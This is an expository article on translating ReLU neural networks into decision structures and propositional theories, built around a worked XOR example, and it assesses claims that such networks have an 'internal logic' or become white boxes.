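# Logical readings of ReLU networks and the question of an internal logic

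## ReLU networks, half-spaces and propositional logic

A ReLU (rectified linear unit) network is a neural network in which each hidden unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. For any given input, each hidden unit is either on or off, and once it is known which units are on, the rest of the computation is linear. The network therefore amounts to a set of yes-or-no conditions on the input, with a separate linear formula for each combination of answers that can occur.

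Several groups of researchers have turned this observation into exact translations of ReLU networks, which give the same output as the original network on every input. Some rewrite the network as a decision structure, a tree of questions that ends in a formula. Others rewrite it as a theory in propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "not", or as a formula in a logic whose truth values are all the numbers from 0 to 1. Villani and McBurney (2023), in *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks*, went further and concluded that such a network has an "internal logic". Judging that conclusion requires a few facts about ReLU networks and some definitions from elementary logic.

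### Units, layers and half-spaces

A unit takes a list of numbers x and computes z = w·x + b, where w is a list of weights, one per input, w·x is the sum of each input times its weight, and b is a constant called the bias. The number z is the unit's preactivation, and a ReLU unit outputs max(0, z). Units are arranged in layers. The first hidden layer takes the network's input, and each later layer takes the outputs of the layer before it. The output layer usually computes a weighted sum without a ReLU. Training sets the weights and biases, and all of the translations start from a network in which these are already fixed.

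A unit is on when z is greater than 0 and off otherwise. A first-layer unit is therefore on when the network's input x satisfies w·x + b > 0. If the weights are not all zero, the equation w·x + b = 0 describes a straight line for two inputs, a plane for three, and for more inputs a hyperplane, which is a flat boundary that cuts the space in two. The unit is on at every point on one side of this boundary. Each side is a half-space, so w·x + b > 0 is a half-space condition.

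A half-space is convex, meaning the line segment between any two of its points stays inside it. Any intersection of half-spaces is also convex.

### A small example: network A

Exclusive or (XOR) is the function of two bits that equals 1 when exactly one of them is 1. No linear method can solve it, which made it a well-known obstacle in early AI research. Schlüter, Nolte and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Rigorous Understanding of Neural Networks via Semantics-preserving Transformations*, use a continuous version in which x and y can be any numbers from 0 to 1, and the answer is 1 when |x − y| is at least 0.5 and 0 otherwise. They compute |x − y| as the sum of two ReLU units, one for x − y and one for y − x. This works because at most one of the two is nonzero for any input.

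Network A adds a third unit on top of these two:

- h1 = ReLU(x − y)
- h2 = ReLU(y − x)
- h3 = ReLU(h1 + h2 − 0.5)

Its output is h3, so it computes max(0, |x − y| − 0.5). On the input (0.9, 0.2), h1 is 0.7, h2 is 0 and h3 is 0.2. On (0.6, 0.4), h1 is 0.2 and the preactivation of h3 is −0.3, so the output is 0. The output is positive exactly when |x − y| is greater than 0.5. If a positive output counts as 1, this matches the continuous XOR problem except on the two lines where |x − y| equals 0.5. There the classifier of Schlüter and colleagues gives 1 and network A gives 0.

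The unit h1 is on below the diagonal of the square, where x > y, and h2 is on above it, so both are half-space conditions. The unit h3 is on in two separate triangles, one at the corner (1, 0) and one at the corner (0, 1), each covering an eighth of the square. It is not a half-space condition, because any half-space that contains both corners also contains their midpoint, (0.5, 0.5), where h3 is off.

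Fixing the states of h1 and h2 gives half-spaces again. If h1 is on and h2 is off, the preactivation of h3 is x − y − 0.5, so "h3 is on" means x − y > 0.5. If h2 is on and h1 is off, it means y − x > 0.5. If both are off, the preactivation is −0.5, so h3 cannot be on. Villani and McBurney likewise say that, in general, a first-layer unit represents one half-space, while a second-layer unit can represent a collection of them, depending on the states of the units before it.

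Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, describe this geometrically, treating the boundary of a deeper unit, the set of inputs where its preactivation is exactly zero, as a "bent hyperplane". Except for unusual choices of weights, the boundary is a single flat hyperplane inside each region that the earlier layers cut out, and it can bend only where it meets the boundary of an earlier unit. In network A, the boundary of h3 consists of two parallel lines, one on each side of the diagonal. The statement "h3 is on" can therefore count either as one elementary proposition about a unit, true in two places, or as several propositions about the input, each of which applies only in its own context.

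### Activation patterns and regions

The activation pattern of an input lists which hidden units are on and which are off. In network A, each pattern is a string of three digits for h1, h2 and h3, in that order, with 1 for on and 0 for off. Five of the eight conceivable patterns occur.

| Pattern | Where in the square | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | only on the line x = y | 0 |
| 100 | 0 < x − y ≤ 0.5 | 0 |
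| 010 | 0 < y − x ≤ 0.5 | 0 |
| 101 | x − y > 0.5 | x − y − 0.5 |
| 011 | y − x > 0.5 | y − x − 0.5 |
| 001 | nowhere: it would need −0.5 > 0 | none |
| 110 | nowhere: it would need x > y and y > x | none |
| 111 | nowhere, for the same reason as 110 | none |

An activation region is the set of all inputs that share a pattern. Usually, many conceivable patterns have no region. Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues (2020), in *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks*, construct a toy network with two inputs and six hidden units, in which 22 of the 64 conceivable patterns occur. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, work through another six-unit example in which seven patterns occur, two of them only along a ray.

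The row for the line x = y depends on a convention. On this diagonal, h1 and h2 both have a preactivation of exactly zero, which counts as off under the rule used here. Stargalla and colleagues follow the same rule and call only the full-dimensional regions "proper"; network A has four of these. Sudjianto and colleagues, like Schlüter and colleagues, define a unit as on when its preactivation is zero or more, which gives the diagonal the pattern 110. Hanin and Rolnick use strict inequalities for both on and off, so the diagonal belongs to no region. A logical description meant to hold for every input has to assign a truth value to "h1 is on" along the diagonal, but the network's outputs are the same under every convention and so don't determine which value to assign.

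The list of impossible patterns can also change when the weights change slightly. The weights of h2 are those of h1 with the signs reversed. Finkel, Fu and Wu (2026), in *Canonical activation patterns and ReLU pattern varieties*, prove that when two first-layer units are opposites in this sense, in a network with no biases and at least two inputs, an arbitrarily small change to the weights can produce inputs at which both are on. The argument also applies to network A because its first layer has no biases. For example, replacing y − x in h2 with 1.1y − x turns both units on at (0.84, 0.8). The pattern 110 then occurs in a thin wedge next to the diagonal, and 000 occurs only at (0, 0) instead of along a whole line. Training would hardly ever produce two exactly opposite units, so a trained network that approximates network A would probably have such a wedge.

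### Why the network is affine on each region

An affine function is a linear function plus a constant, Wx + b, where W is a matrix and b a list of numbers. A ReLU network is affine on each activation region. To see why, let W₁ be the matrix of the first hidden layer's weights, with one row per unit, and b₁ the list of its biases. The layer's preactivations are W₁x + b₁, and ReLU sets the negative ones to zero. For inputs with a known activation pattern, we can get the same result by multiplying the preactivations by a diagonal matrix D₁ that has a 1 on the diagonal for each unit that is on and a 0 for each unit that is off. The layer's output is then D₁(W₁x + b₁), which no longer contains the ReLU.

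Doing this in every layer and substituting each result into the next gives, for a network with two hidden layers,

$$f(x) = W_3D_2W_2D_1W_1\,x \;+\; W_3D_2W_2D_1b_1 + W_3D_2b_2 + b_3.$$

With L hidden layers, the matrix in front of x is

$$W_{L+1}D_LW_L\cdots D_1W_1,$$

and the remaining terms are again constants. For networks without biases the product is the whole formula, and this is the version Finkel and colleagues use. Sudjianto and colleagues derive the version with biases and call the resulting function the local linear model of the region. The matrices W are the same for every input. The matrices D change from one region to the next, which is why the network as a whole is not affine.

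In network A, on the region with pattern 101, D₁ keeps h1 and deletes h2, and D₂ is the number 1. The output layer just passes h3 on, so W₃ is also 1. The product comes to

$$\begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1 & -1\\ -1 & 1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1 & -1\end{pmatrix},$$

and the only bias, −0.5, supplies the constant. The result is x − y − 0.5, as in the table. On the region with pattern 100, D₂ is 0 and everything vanishes.

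The same substitution explains why activation regions are convex. With the states of the earlier units fixed, each unit's preactivation is an affine function of the input, so "this unit is on" and "this unit is off" each describe one side of a hyperplane (or, if the preactivation is constant, all inputs or none). A region is the intersection of these sets, one per unit.

Different regions can have the same formula. In network A, the patterns 000, 100 and 010 all give the constant 0, and their regions together form the band where |x − y| is at most 0.5. Hanin and Rolnick warn that the literature often confuses activation regions with linear regions, the pieces on which a single affine formula gives the function. Network A has three linear regions but four proper activation regions. Stargalla and colleagues found six non-equivalent definitions of a region in use. The two based on activation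 patterns depend on how the network is built, while the other four depend only on the function it computes.

### Propositional logic and Boolean algebras

Propositional logic studies how the truth of compound sentences depends on the truth of their parts. Its simplest formulas are propositional variables, which stand for statements that are either true or false and are not broken down further. The connectives ¬ ("not"), ∧ ("and") and ∨ ("or") build longer formulas from them. A valuation assigns true or false to each variable, which determines the truth value of every formula. With n variables there are 2ⁿ valuations. A formula is satisfiable if some valuation makes it true, and one formula is a consequence of another if it is true under every valuation that makes the other true (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Propositional Logic*, 2023).

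For network A, let p₁, p₂ and p₃ stand for "h1 is on", "h2 is on" and "h3 is on". Each input's activation pattern is then a valuation of these variables, and the eight conceivable patterns are the eight valuations. The formula p₁ ∧ p₂ is satisfiable in propositional logic because two variables can both be true. No input makes it true in network A because of the network's weights, which the propositional variables don't represent.

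Axioms restore such facts. An axiom is a formula stipulated to be true, and a theory is a set of axioms together with everything that follows from them. Adding the axiom ¬(p₁ ∧ p₂) excludes the valuations 110 and 111, but checking that the axiom is correct still requires arithmetic on the weights.

A Boolean algebra is the algebraic counterpart of this. The basic example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Mathematics of Boolean Algebra* is a collection of subsets of some set that is closed under union, intersection and complement, which correspond to "or", "and" and "not". The algebra generated by a few subsets contains every set that these operations can produce from them. The set of inputs where h1 is on, the set where h2 is on, and their complements intersect to cut the square into three non-empty pieces: x > y, y > x and x = y. The generated algebra has eight members, one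 for each way of choosing some, all or none of the pieces. If some inputs also turned on both h1 and h2, there would be four pieces and sixteen members. The algebra is smaller because h1 and h2 are never on together.

One can also build a Boolean algebra directly from a theory by treating two formulas as the same element whenever the axioms prove them equivalent. This is called the theory's Lindenbaum–Tarski algebra. For example, under the axiom ¬(p₁ ∧ p₂), p₁ and p₁ ∧ ¬p₂ are the same element.

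### Two senses of "internal logic"

Villani and McBurney give the title "internal logic" to a corollary which states, in outline, that the activation conditions of a ReLU network generate the Lindenbaum–Tarski algebra of a propositional theory. In the discussion after the corollary, they call half-space conditions "the alphabet of the neural network's reasoning". This remark sounds like a claim about how the network arrives at its answers, which is different from the corollary's claim about an algebra of sets.

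In the formal sense, a network's internal logic is the algebra that its activation conditions generate. Every ReLU network has one, even an untrained network with random weights, so having one is not evidence that a network has learned to do anything sensible. In the causal sense, the internal logic is the series of steps by which the network reaches its output. To support a claim about these steps, researchers have to show that the output depends on them, for instance by changing a unit's value and observing the effects downstream.

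Even in network A, the algebra contains a few distinctions that the computation does not use. It distinguishes the pattern 101 from the pattern 011, but h3 depends only on the sum of h1 and h2, so exchanging their values would leave the output unchanged. The algebra also contains the set of inputs for which either x = y or x − y > 0.5, and no step of the computation singles out that set. A causal account would be shorter, saying only that the network subtracts 0.5 from the distance between x and y and outputs the result if it is positive. With three units, anyone can read this off the weights. In a network with millions of units, the algebra still follows from the definition, but researchers have to discover the causal account.

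## The network as a decision structure

Network A works like a set of if-then rules. For example, if x − y is greater than 0.5, the output is x − y − 0.5. Schlüter and colleagues developed a method for translating any ReLU network into such rules, arranged as a decision structure with half-space conditions at its nodes and affine functions at its leaves. They also defined operations on these structures that can subtract one network from another or describe every input that a network assigns to a given class. These operations are much of the reason to use the translation, because a plain list of regions and formulas would be just as exact.

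### Trees, shared branches and operations on leaves

The construction starts with algebraic decision trees in general. An algebra is a set with operations on its members, such as the real numbers with addition and multiplication. An algebraic decision tree is empty, a single leaf that holds a member of the algebra, or a test with two smaller trees below it, one for each answer. We write (p, l, r) for a test p with the tree l below "yes" and the tree r below "no". To evaluate a tree on an input, we follow the answers down from the top to a leaf.

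When two parts of a tree are equivalent, node merging keeps one, redirects to it every arrow that led to the other, and deletes any node that can no longer be reached. The replaced part must not lie below the one that stays, because redirecting its arrows would then create a loop. Merging turns a tree into an algebraic decision structure, whose branches can rejoin.

Two simplifications shrink a structure without changing the function it computes:

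- Semantic reduction merges two nodes if they give the same value on every input, even when the tests below them look different.
- Vacuity reduction removes a test whose answer already follows from the earlier ones. After the answer "yes" to x > y, the answer to y > x can only be "no". The "yes" branch is then an infeasible path, and the test is unnecessary.

Any operation on the leaves extends to whole structures, which Schlüter and colleagues call lifting. For addition, with a standing for a leaf and t for any structure, the rules are

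$$a + (p, l, r) = (p,\; a + l,\; a + r), \qquad (p, l, r) + t = (p,\; l + t,\; r + t).$$

Adding two decision structures in effect replaces each leaf of the first with a copy of the second and adds the old leaf's value to every leaf of that copy. Each path in the result is a path through the first structure followed by a path through the second, so every input reaches the sum of the values that the two structures give it. Subtraction and tests of equality work the same way. The size of the result can be as large as the product of the two original sizes.

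### Running a network on symbols

Schlüter and colleagues obtain a decision structure from a network using symbolic execution, a technique from program analysis that runs a program on a symbol x instead of a concrete input. At each branching point, it follows both branches and records the condition for taking each one. ReLU networks suit this technique well because they have no loops and compute only affine functions between branching points. A single formula can therefore summarise everything the network has computed so far, and every condition becomes a linear inequality in the original input.

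The execution handles one ReLU at a time and keeps track of three things: the part of the network still to run, the affine function α computed so far, and the path condition π, which joins all the conditions so far with "and". At the start, α returns the input unchanged and π is simply "true". Three rules then apply:

- Affine step: if the next part of the network is an affine function α′, replace α with α′ ∘ α, meaning α followed by α′. The path condition stays the same.
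- Unit on: keep α, and add to π the condition that the unit's coordinate of α(x) is greater than 0.
- Unit off: set that coordinate of α to zero, and add the opposite condition to π.

(The strict inequality follows the convention used in the table for network A.)

On one path through network A, h1 is on, h2 is off and h3 is on. The first affine step gives the pair (x − y, y − x). Turning h1 on adds the condition x − y > 0. Turning h2 off changes the pair to (x − y, 0) and adds y − x ≤ 0, which the previous condition already implies. The next affine step adds the two coordinates and subtracts 0.5, giving x − y − 0.5. Turning h3 on adds x − y − 0.5 > 0. The path therefore ends with the formula x − y − 0.5 and the condition x − y > 0.5, matching the row for pattern 101.

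Schlüter and colleagues prove that the path conditions divide the input space into non-overlapping polyhedra (intersections of half-spaces), and that the formula at the end of an input's path gives exactly the network's output. To prove this, they compare an ordinary run with the corresponding symbolic run and check that each rule preserves the match between them.

The execution is then easy to translate into a tree, with a test at each point where the execution splits and a leaf for each completed run. With merging allowed, the result is a typed affine decision structure, or TADS. "Typed" means that each structure has a fixed number of inputs and outputs, so that only compatible structures can be combined.

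### Network A as a TADS

Network A has three units, so its full tree has eight paths. Three are infeasible, for the reasons given in the table of patterns, which leaves five paths and four tests: x − y > 0, x − y > 0.5, y − x > 0 and y − x > 0.5.

Semantic reduction simplifies this further. Three of the five leaves hold the constant 0 and merge into one. The test y − x > 0 also disappears, because it gives the same value on every input as the test y − x > 0.5 directly below it: if y − x is not even greater than 0, it is not greater than 0.5, and the result is 0 either way. The reduced structure has three tests and three different leaves:

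- Is x − y > 0?
  - If yes, is x − y > 0.5?
    - If yes, the output is x − y − 0.5.
    - If no, the output is 0.
  - If no, is y − x > 0.5?
    - If yes, the output is y − x − 0.5.
    - If no, the output is 0.

A smaller structure computes the same function with only two tests. It tests x − y > 0.5 first and, if the answer is no, tests y − x > 0.5. Neither test is the condition of h1 or h2. Merging cannot produce this structure, because no other node in the three-test structure computes the same function as its top node.

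Schlüter and colleagues acknowledge that their structures have no canonical form, or standard version for each function. Binary decision diagrams, an older structure for functions of true-or-false variables, have one once the order of the variables is fixed. In a network, the tests for later layers depend on the answers for earlier layers, and two tests are almost never the same. Schlüter and colleagues say that imposing an order would typically produce structures whose size is doubly exponential in the number of units.

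### Composition and what it hides

The same translation can proceed layer by layer. Each layer becomes a small TADS of its own, and a composition operator, written ⋈, joins them:

$$\alpha \bowtie \alpha' = \alpha' \circ \alpha, \qquad \alpha \bowtie (p, l, r) = (p \circ \alpha,\; \alpha \bowtie l,\; \alpha \bowtie r), \qquad (p, l, r) \bowtie t = (p,\; l \bowtie t,\; r \bowtie t).$$

Composition and lifting differ in the middle rule. A test p in the second layer applies to the outputs of the first layer, and the rule replaces it with p ∘ α, a test on the original input.

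In network A, let u and v be the outputs of h1 and h2. The second layer has one test, u + v − 0.5 > 0. The first layer has three feasible leaves, (x − y, 0), (0, y − x) and (0, 0). Composition places a copy of the test under each leaf, with the leaf's values substituted for u and v. The copies are the conditions already found for h3: x − y > 0.5, y − x > 0.5 and −0.5 > 0, the last of which always fails.

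All the tests now concern the input directly, so the structure can be read without reference to hidden units. The TADS gives the right output on every input, but it no longer shows that two of its tests came from one unit that performs the same subtraction in both cases.

### Comparing networks

A simpler network outputs |x − y|. Its TADS has one test, x − y > 0, with the leaves x − y and y − x. Subtracting network A's TADS from this one and removing the infeasible paths gives a structure whose leaves are 0.5 where |x − y| > 0.5, and x − y or y − x elsewhere. This structure gives the exact difference between the two networks at every point, so it shows that they are not equivalent but never differ by more than 0.5.

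Two networks are equivalent when their difference is zero on every feasible path. Schlüter and colleagues show that deciding this takes time quadratic in the number of regions, which they count as the number of paths. This bound applies once both decision structures have been built, and the number of regions can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

Exact equivalence is rarely what matters in practice, so they also define ε-similarity, which holds when two networks never differ by more than a chosen ε. For structures t₁ and t₂, the expression

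$$\mathrm{ReLU}(t_1 - t_2 - \varepsilon) + \mathrm{ReLU}(t_2 - t_1 - \varepsilon)$$

is zero wherever the difference is at most ε, and elsewhere it gives the amount by which the difference exceeds ε. This check is also quadratic in the number of regions.

Schlüter and colleagues tried these operations on two networks with the same architecture, which they had trained on the continuous XOR problem using different training settings. Both were much larger than the hand-built solution, because substantially smaller networks failed to learn the task well. The TADS of the difference was about twice the size of either original. With ε set to 0.3, it shrank considerably, and the outputs differed by more than 0.3 in only eight regions, all near the centre of the square. This makes sense, because the XOR problem specifies values only at the corners.

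A classifier that outputs 1 when the network's value is at least 0.5, and 0 otherwise, jumps at the threshold. ReLU networks compute continuous functions, so they cannot represent this jump, but a TADS can. Composing each network's TADS with the threshold yields a class characterisation, an exact description of the inputs that receive each class. The two classifiers agreed in the centre, where the raw outputs differed most, and disagreed mainly along the borders between the classes. Testing a sample of inputs might have suggested the same pattern but could not have ruled out further disagreements between the sampled points.

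### Handwritten digits

*The Power of Typed Affine Decision Structures* (Nolte, Schlüter and colleagues, 2023) uses the method to study robustness on MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 × 28 pixels. A classifier is ε-robust around a correctly classified image if changing its pixels by at most ε each never changes the predicted digit. An altered image within that range that is classified as a different digit is an adversarial example.

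Robustness concerns only a small neighbourhood of an image, so they introduced precondition projection, which restricts a TADS to a chosen polyhedron and removes all paths that never enter it. The network has one output per digit, and they also built a TADS that selects the largest. It compares the first two outputs, then the larger of those with the third, and so on. Composing this TADS with the restricted one gives a structure whose leaves are digits. The network is robust around the image exactly when every feasible path leads to the correct digit. If some feasible paths lead to other digits, their conditions describe all the adversarial examples in the neighbourhood.

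With 784 inputs, this direct approach works only for small networks. Nolte and colleagues therefore reduced the number of inputs with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which data varies most. An image then enters the network as a few coordinates along these directions instead of 784 pixel values. Robustness in the reduced space implies robustness to small pixel changes. If no pixel changes by more than ε, no coordinate changes by more than a constant times ε. For the first six components of MNIST, this constant is about 20, so a proof of robustness for coordinate changes of up to 0.3 would cover pixel changes of up to about 0.015. However, a failure in the reduced space need not correspond to an adversarial example with such small pixel changes.

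The networks in the study had five layers of ten units. With two PCA coordinates as inputs, accuracy on the test images was 46%, and the TADS for the neighbourhood of one image of a 9 had 51 nodes. Some of its paths led to the wrong digit, and one of these yielded an image that looked almost identical to the original, but the network classified it as a 5. With six coordinates, accuracy rose to 74%, and the TADS around an image of a 1 had about 4,600 nodes. The unrestricted network reached 91%. Nolte and colleagues could come close to that accuracy with a tenth as many inputs, but the two TADS they measured belong to the much less accurate networks. They also state that TADS do not yet scale as well as the best verification tools.

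The reduction changes the network under study. Nolte and colleagues accept this because they see no merit in a trained network beyond the accuracy of its predictions. That is reasonable for an engineer who needs a classifier with guarantees and can choose which one to use. But someone who wants to know what logic a particular network follows learns about the reduced network instead.

### Larger trees and the affinitree software

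Schlüter's doctoral thesis, *Towards Formal Explainability* (2025), continues this work but replaces TADS with AffTrees, which have the same kinds of tests and leaves but no shared branches. Schlüter gives up sharing because two different subtrees of a real network almost never compute the same function. Classification is an exception. Many leaves there hold the same class, so some merging near the bottom of the tree is worthwhile.

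Most of the savings come from removing infeasible paths early. Because the tree grows layer by layer, removing a path prevents all of its later continuations. A path is feasible if its set of linear inequalities has a solution, which standard methods can check quickly. Schlüter avoids about half of these checks. Once the method has found a point that satisfies all the conditions down to some node, that point must satisfy one of the two branches below it, so only the other branch needs a check.

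Tests on 3,000 small networks trained on six datasets showed infeasible paths in every architecture, and their share increased in deeper layers. In the first hidden layer, they appeared only when there were more units than inputs. Network A, with two first-layer units and two inputs, is an exception only because the weights of h1 and h2 are exact opposites.

The most detailed measurements come from a network that predicted, from 1994 US census data, whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. It had eight inputs and four hidden layers of ten units, and was right 83.5% of the time. A tree that branched on whether each of the 40 units was active would have 2⁴⁰ paths, about a trillion. Schlüter fixed the input for sex, restricted the other inputs to a range of probable values and removed the infeasible paths. The resulting tree for men had 81,803 nodes, and the one for women had 10,789.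 Subtracting one from the other gave a tree of 808,713 nodes, which describes every case in that range where changing only the recorded sex changes the prediction. This happened for about 13% of the people in the test data.

Nobody can read a tree of that size, so Schlüter's thesis shows two-dimensional slices, in which two inputs, such as age and weekly working hours, vary while the others stay fixed at one person's values. In the most extreme slice, the prediction depended on sex across 72% of the area. Schlüter used the same approach to examine a network with 784 inputs, trained to recognise clothing in Fashion-MNIST images. A slice through an adversarial example of a coat contained areas that the network classified as a bag or as trousers. These slices are exact, but they cover only a tiny part of the input space.

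Schlüter and co-developers have released the method as affinitree, an open-source Rust library. A user supplies the network's layers, and the library translates them, composes the results and removes infeasible paths. One of its examples is an MNIST network with seven PCA coordinates as inputs, three hidden layers of five units and ten outputs.

### Forerunners and variants

Jaakkola and Lee equated networks with trees before Schlüter and colleagues did, in *Locally Constant Networks* (2020). They used the fact that a ReLU network's slopes are constant on each region to build networks with piecewise constant outputs, and proved that these networks and decision trees can represent the same functions. In their construction, M units are enough to represent a tree with 2ᴹ leaves whose tests combine several inputs. The network is much smaller because different branches of the tree share the same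 weights. Translating a network into a tree removes this sharing, so the resulting tree can be very large.

Aytekin (2022), in *Neural Networks are Decision Trees*, made the broadest claim, that a network with any activation function is exactly equivalent to a decision tree. The analysis covers fully connected and convolutional networks, with or without skip connections and normalisation. Besides interpretability, Aytekin points to savings in computation for some small networks. For ReLU and other piecewise linear activation functions, the claim agrees with the results above. For curved activation functions, it holds only under a looser definition of a tree, because a finite tree with linear tests and affine leaves can compute only piecewise affine functions. *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (2025) stays within this limit by leaving a curved function in the output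 layer out of the tree and applying it afterwards.

Villani and McBurney present their version as a formal proof of Aytekin's observations. They use multivariate regression trees, which are binary trees with half-space conditions on the branches and a linear model at each leaf. Their theorem is that every feedforward ReLU network computes the same function as some such tree. They construct the tree by giving each activation pattern its own path, with the corresponding affine function at the leaf.

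The theorem is correct, but one step of the proof needs repair. That step matches the tree's nodes one to one with the network's units, but a binary tree with a separate path for every pattern needs many more nodes. For network A, eight paths require seven tests, but there are only three units. The argument works if each unit corresponds to a whole level of the tree. The construction includes neither merging nor the removal of infeasible paths, and Villani and McBurney acknowledge that finding and storing all the regions is a challenge. Their proof shows that a tree exists, while Schlüter and colleagues also provide ways to reduce the tree and calculate with it.

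### Whether a decision structure is a white box

Schlüter and colleagues call TADS white-box models, the term in explainable AI research for models whose workings people can follow. They rely on a survey by Guidotti and colleagues, which found that researchers recognise only decision trees, rules and linear models as easy for people to understand. Since a TADS is built like a decision tree and has linear models at its leaves, they conclude that it is a precise explanation of the network. Villani and McBurney go further and write that the tree lets us fully comprehend the network's global behaviour.

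This argument applies a claim about decision trees in general to every decision tree. The decision trees that people find easy to understand usually have a few levels, test one familiar quantity at a time, such as whether a person is over 40, and end in a simple answer. A test in a TADS, by contrast, can combine all the inputs. For a network that reads MNIST images directly, a single test can involve 784 weights, and each leaf can hold ten formulas of the same length. Size is a problem even when there are few inputs. The census network has only 442 weights and biases, but its tree for men has 81,803 nodes. If being a decision tree were enough to make a model understandable, translating this network into a tree would have made it easier to understand, which is hard to believe given the tree's size.

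A better defence is that each path is easy to follow. In the census network, the path for one person has at most 40 tests and ends in one affine formula per output, which together account exactly for that person's result. But running the network on the input and noting which units are on gives the same conditions and formulas without a tree. The structure is mainly useful for questions about many inputs at once, such as where two networks disagree. A computer can work through the full structure, and a person can read the answer when it is short, as with the eight regions near the centre of the XOR square. On this view, a TADS is more like a database that supports exact queries than an explanation that someone reads.

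According to Schlüter's thesis, the internal representations of networks are hard to understand because they are non-linear, distributed across many units, and sub-symbolic, meaning that they do not correspond to human concepts. The thesis says that the translation removes the first two difficulties. The third remains, so the tests in the tree may still mean nothing to a person.

Schlüter and colleagues acknowledge that a TADS may be exponentially larger than its network. They describe the translation as accepting greater size in exchange for transparency, which turns the problem of explanation into one of scale. They suggest three ways to reduce the size: removing noise left over from training, accepting small and controlled changes to the function, and building large networks from parts that can be analysed separately. They point out that the first two are circular, because simplifying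 a structure requires having it first, and for a large network it may be impossible to build the structure without simplifying it along the way. They are most hopeful about the third, but training the parts of a network together tends to blur the boundaries between them. Designers would have to preserve those boundaries during training, which does not help with networks that already exist.

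## The network as a theory in propositional logic

A decision structure tests a network's conditions in a fixed order. Villani and McBurney also describe a network without such an order, as a set of propositions and the logical relations between them. They prove a lemma about which inputs produce a given activation pattern, then use it to derive the corollary titled "internal logic".

### From activation conditions to a theory

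According to the lemma, the region of any activation pattern is an intersection of half-spaces, one for each hidden unit. The proof applies, layer by layer, the same substitution that shows why activation regions are convex. Villani and McBurney call the result a hierarchy of concepts. The first layer divides the input space into contexts, and each later layer divides each context further, though some of the resulting parts are empty.

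To cover "on" and "off" with one formula, they multiply a unit's weights by 1 if it is on and by −1 if it is off, but they mistakenly leave its bias unchanged. A unit is off when w·x + b ≤ 0, so the bias has to change sign along with the weights. In network A, their formula would describe the region of pattern 100 by the conditions x − y > 0 and −(x − y) − 0.5 > 0. No input satisfies both, but the real region covers three eighths of the square. Their strict inequality also leaves out inputs exactly on a boundary. Reversing the sign of the bias and using "at least 0" for units that are off corrects both errors.

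According to the corollary, the network induces a Boolean algebra, which is the Lindenbaum–Tarski algebra of a theory in classical propositional logic. The theory has one propositional variable per unit, terms formed by joining variables with "and", and axioms that match the structure of the algebra. In the two-sentence proof, each variable stands for the statement that the input lies in the unit's half-space, for all possible activation patterns, and the algebra spanned by these half-spaces gives the theory.

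Villani and McBurney call half-space conditions an alphabet because operations on sets correspond to the connectives of logic. Each condition acts as a letter, since the logic builds longer propositions out of it and does not break it down further. They conclude that we can understand the network's functioning as the evaluation of propositions.

### The theory of network A

As before, let p₁, p₂ and p₃ stand for "h1 is on", "h2 is on" and "h3 is on". Two axioms are enough for network A:

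- ¬(p₁ ∧ p₂): h1 and h2 are never on together.
- p₃ → (p₁ ∨ p₂): h3 is on only if h1 or h2 is on.

The axiom about h1 and h2 excludes the valuations 110 and 111, and the axiom about h3 excludes 001. The other five valuations are exactly the patterns that occur.

Denying every pattern that never occurs produces such axioms for any network. For network A, this gives ¬(p₁ ∧ p₂ ∧ p₃), ¬(p₁ ∧ p₂ ∧ ¬p₃) and ¬(¬p₁ ∧ ¬p₂ ∧ p₃). The first two combine into ¬(p₁ ∧ p₂), and the third is equivalent to p₃ → (p₁ ∨ p₂). A valuation satisfies all the axioms exactly when it is a pattern that can occur, so the axioms record only which patterns are impossible. Some facts about the network then follow by logic alone. For example, if h3 is on and h1 is off, then h2 must be on.

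Two formulas are provably equivalent from the axioms exactly when they have the same truth value under all five valuations that satisfy the axioms. Each element of the Lindenbaum–Tarski algebra therefore corresponds to the set of these valuations that make its formulas true. Every subset of the five occurs, so the algebra has 2⁵ = 32 elements. Without the axioms, there would be eight valuations and 2⁸ = 256 elements.

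We can connect this algebra to the network's inputs by assigning each formula the set of inputs that make it true. The formula p₃ gets the two triangles in the corners, p₁ ∧ ¬p₃ gets the band just below the diagonal, and ¬p₁ ∧ ¬p₂ gets the diagonal itself. "And" becomes intersection, "or" becomes union and "not" becomes complement. Two formulas get the same set exactly when they agree on every pattern that occurs, which is also when the axioms prove them equivalent. The algebra of formulas and the algebra of these sets therefore have the same structure.

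The argument uses nothing specific to network A, so it proves the corollary for every ReLU network, provided that each variable means "this unit is on" and the axioms are the denials of the impossible patterns. Any finite list of yes-or-no properties of inputs, for a ReLU network or not, generates an algebra in the same way. The part specific to ReLU networks is the lemma's guarantee that each pattern's region is an intersection of half-spaces.

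### The same construction in neuroscience

Neuroscientists had already studied a very similar algebra. In *The neural ring* (2012), Curto, Itskov and colleagues study what can be inferred about stimuli from the patterns in which a group of neurons can fire, without knowing which stimulus triggers which neuron. Each neuron i has a receptive field Uᵢ, the set of stimuli that make it fire. Patterns that never occur correspond to relations between receptive fields, such as U₁ ∩ U₂ = ∅ or U₃ ⊆ U₁ ∪ U₂. These two relations are the axioms of network A, written as statements about sets.

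Curto and colleagues also show how to choose the axioms, which the corollary leaves open. They write each relation as a product of terms xᵢ and 1 − xᵢ, where xᵢ is 1 if neuron i fires and 0 otherwise. A relation is minimal if removing any of its factors would also exclude a pattern that does occur. Each set of patterns has a unique complete list of minimal relations, which their algorithm finds. For network A, the list is x₁x₂ and x₃(1 − x₁)(1 − x₂), which again matches the two axioms. In larger cases, some relations on the list can be redundant.

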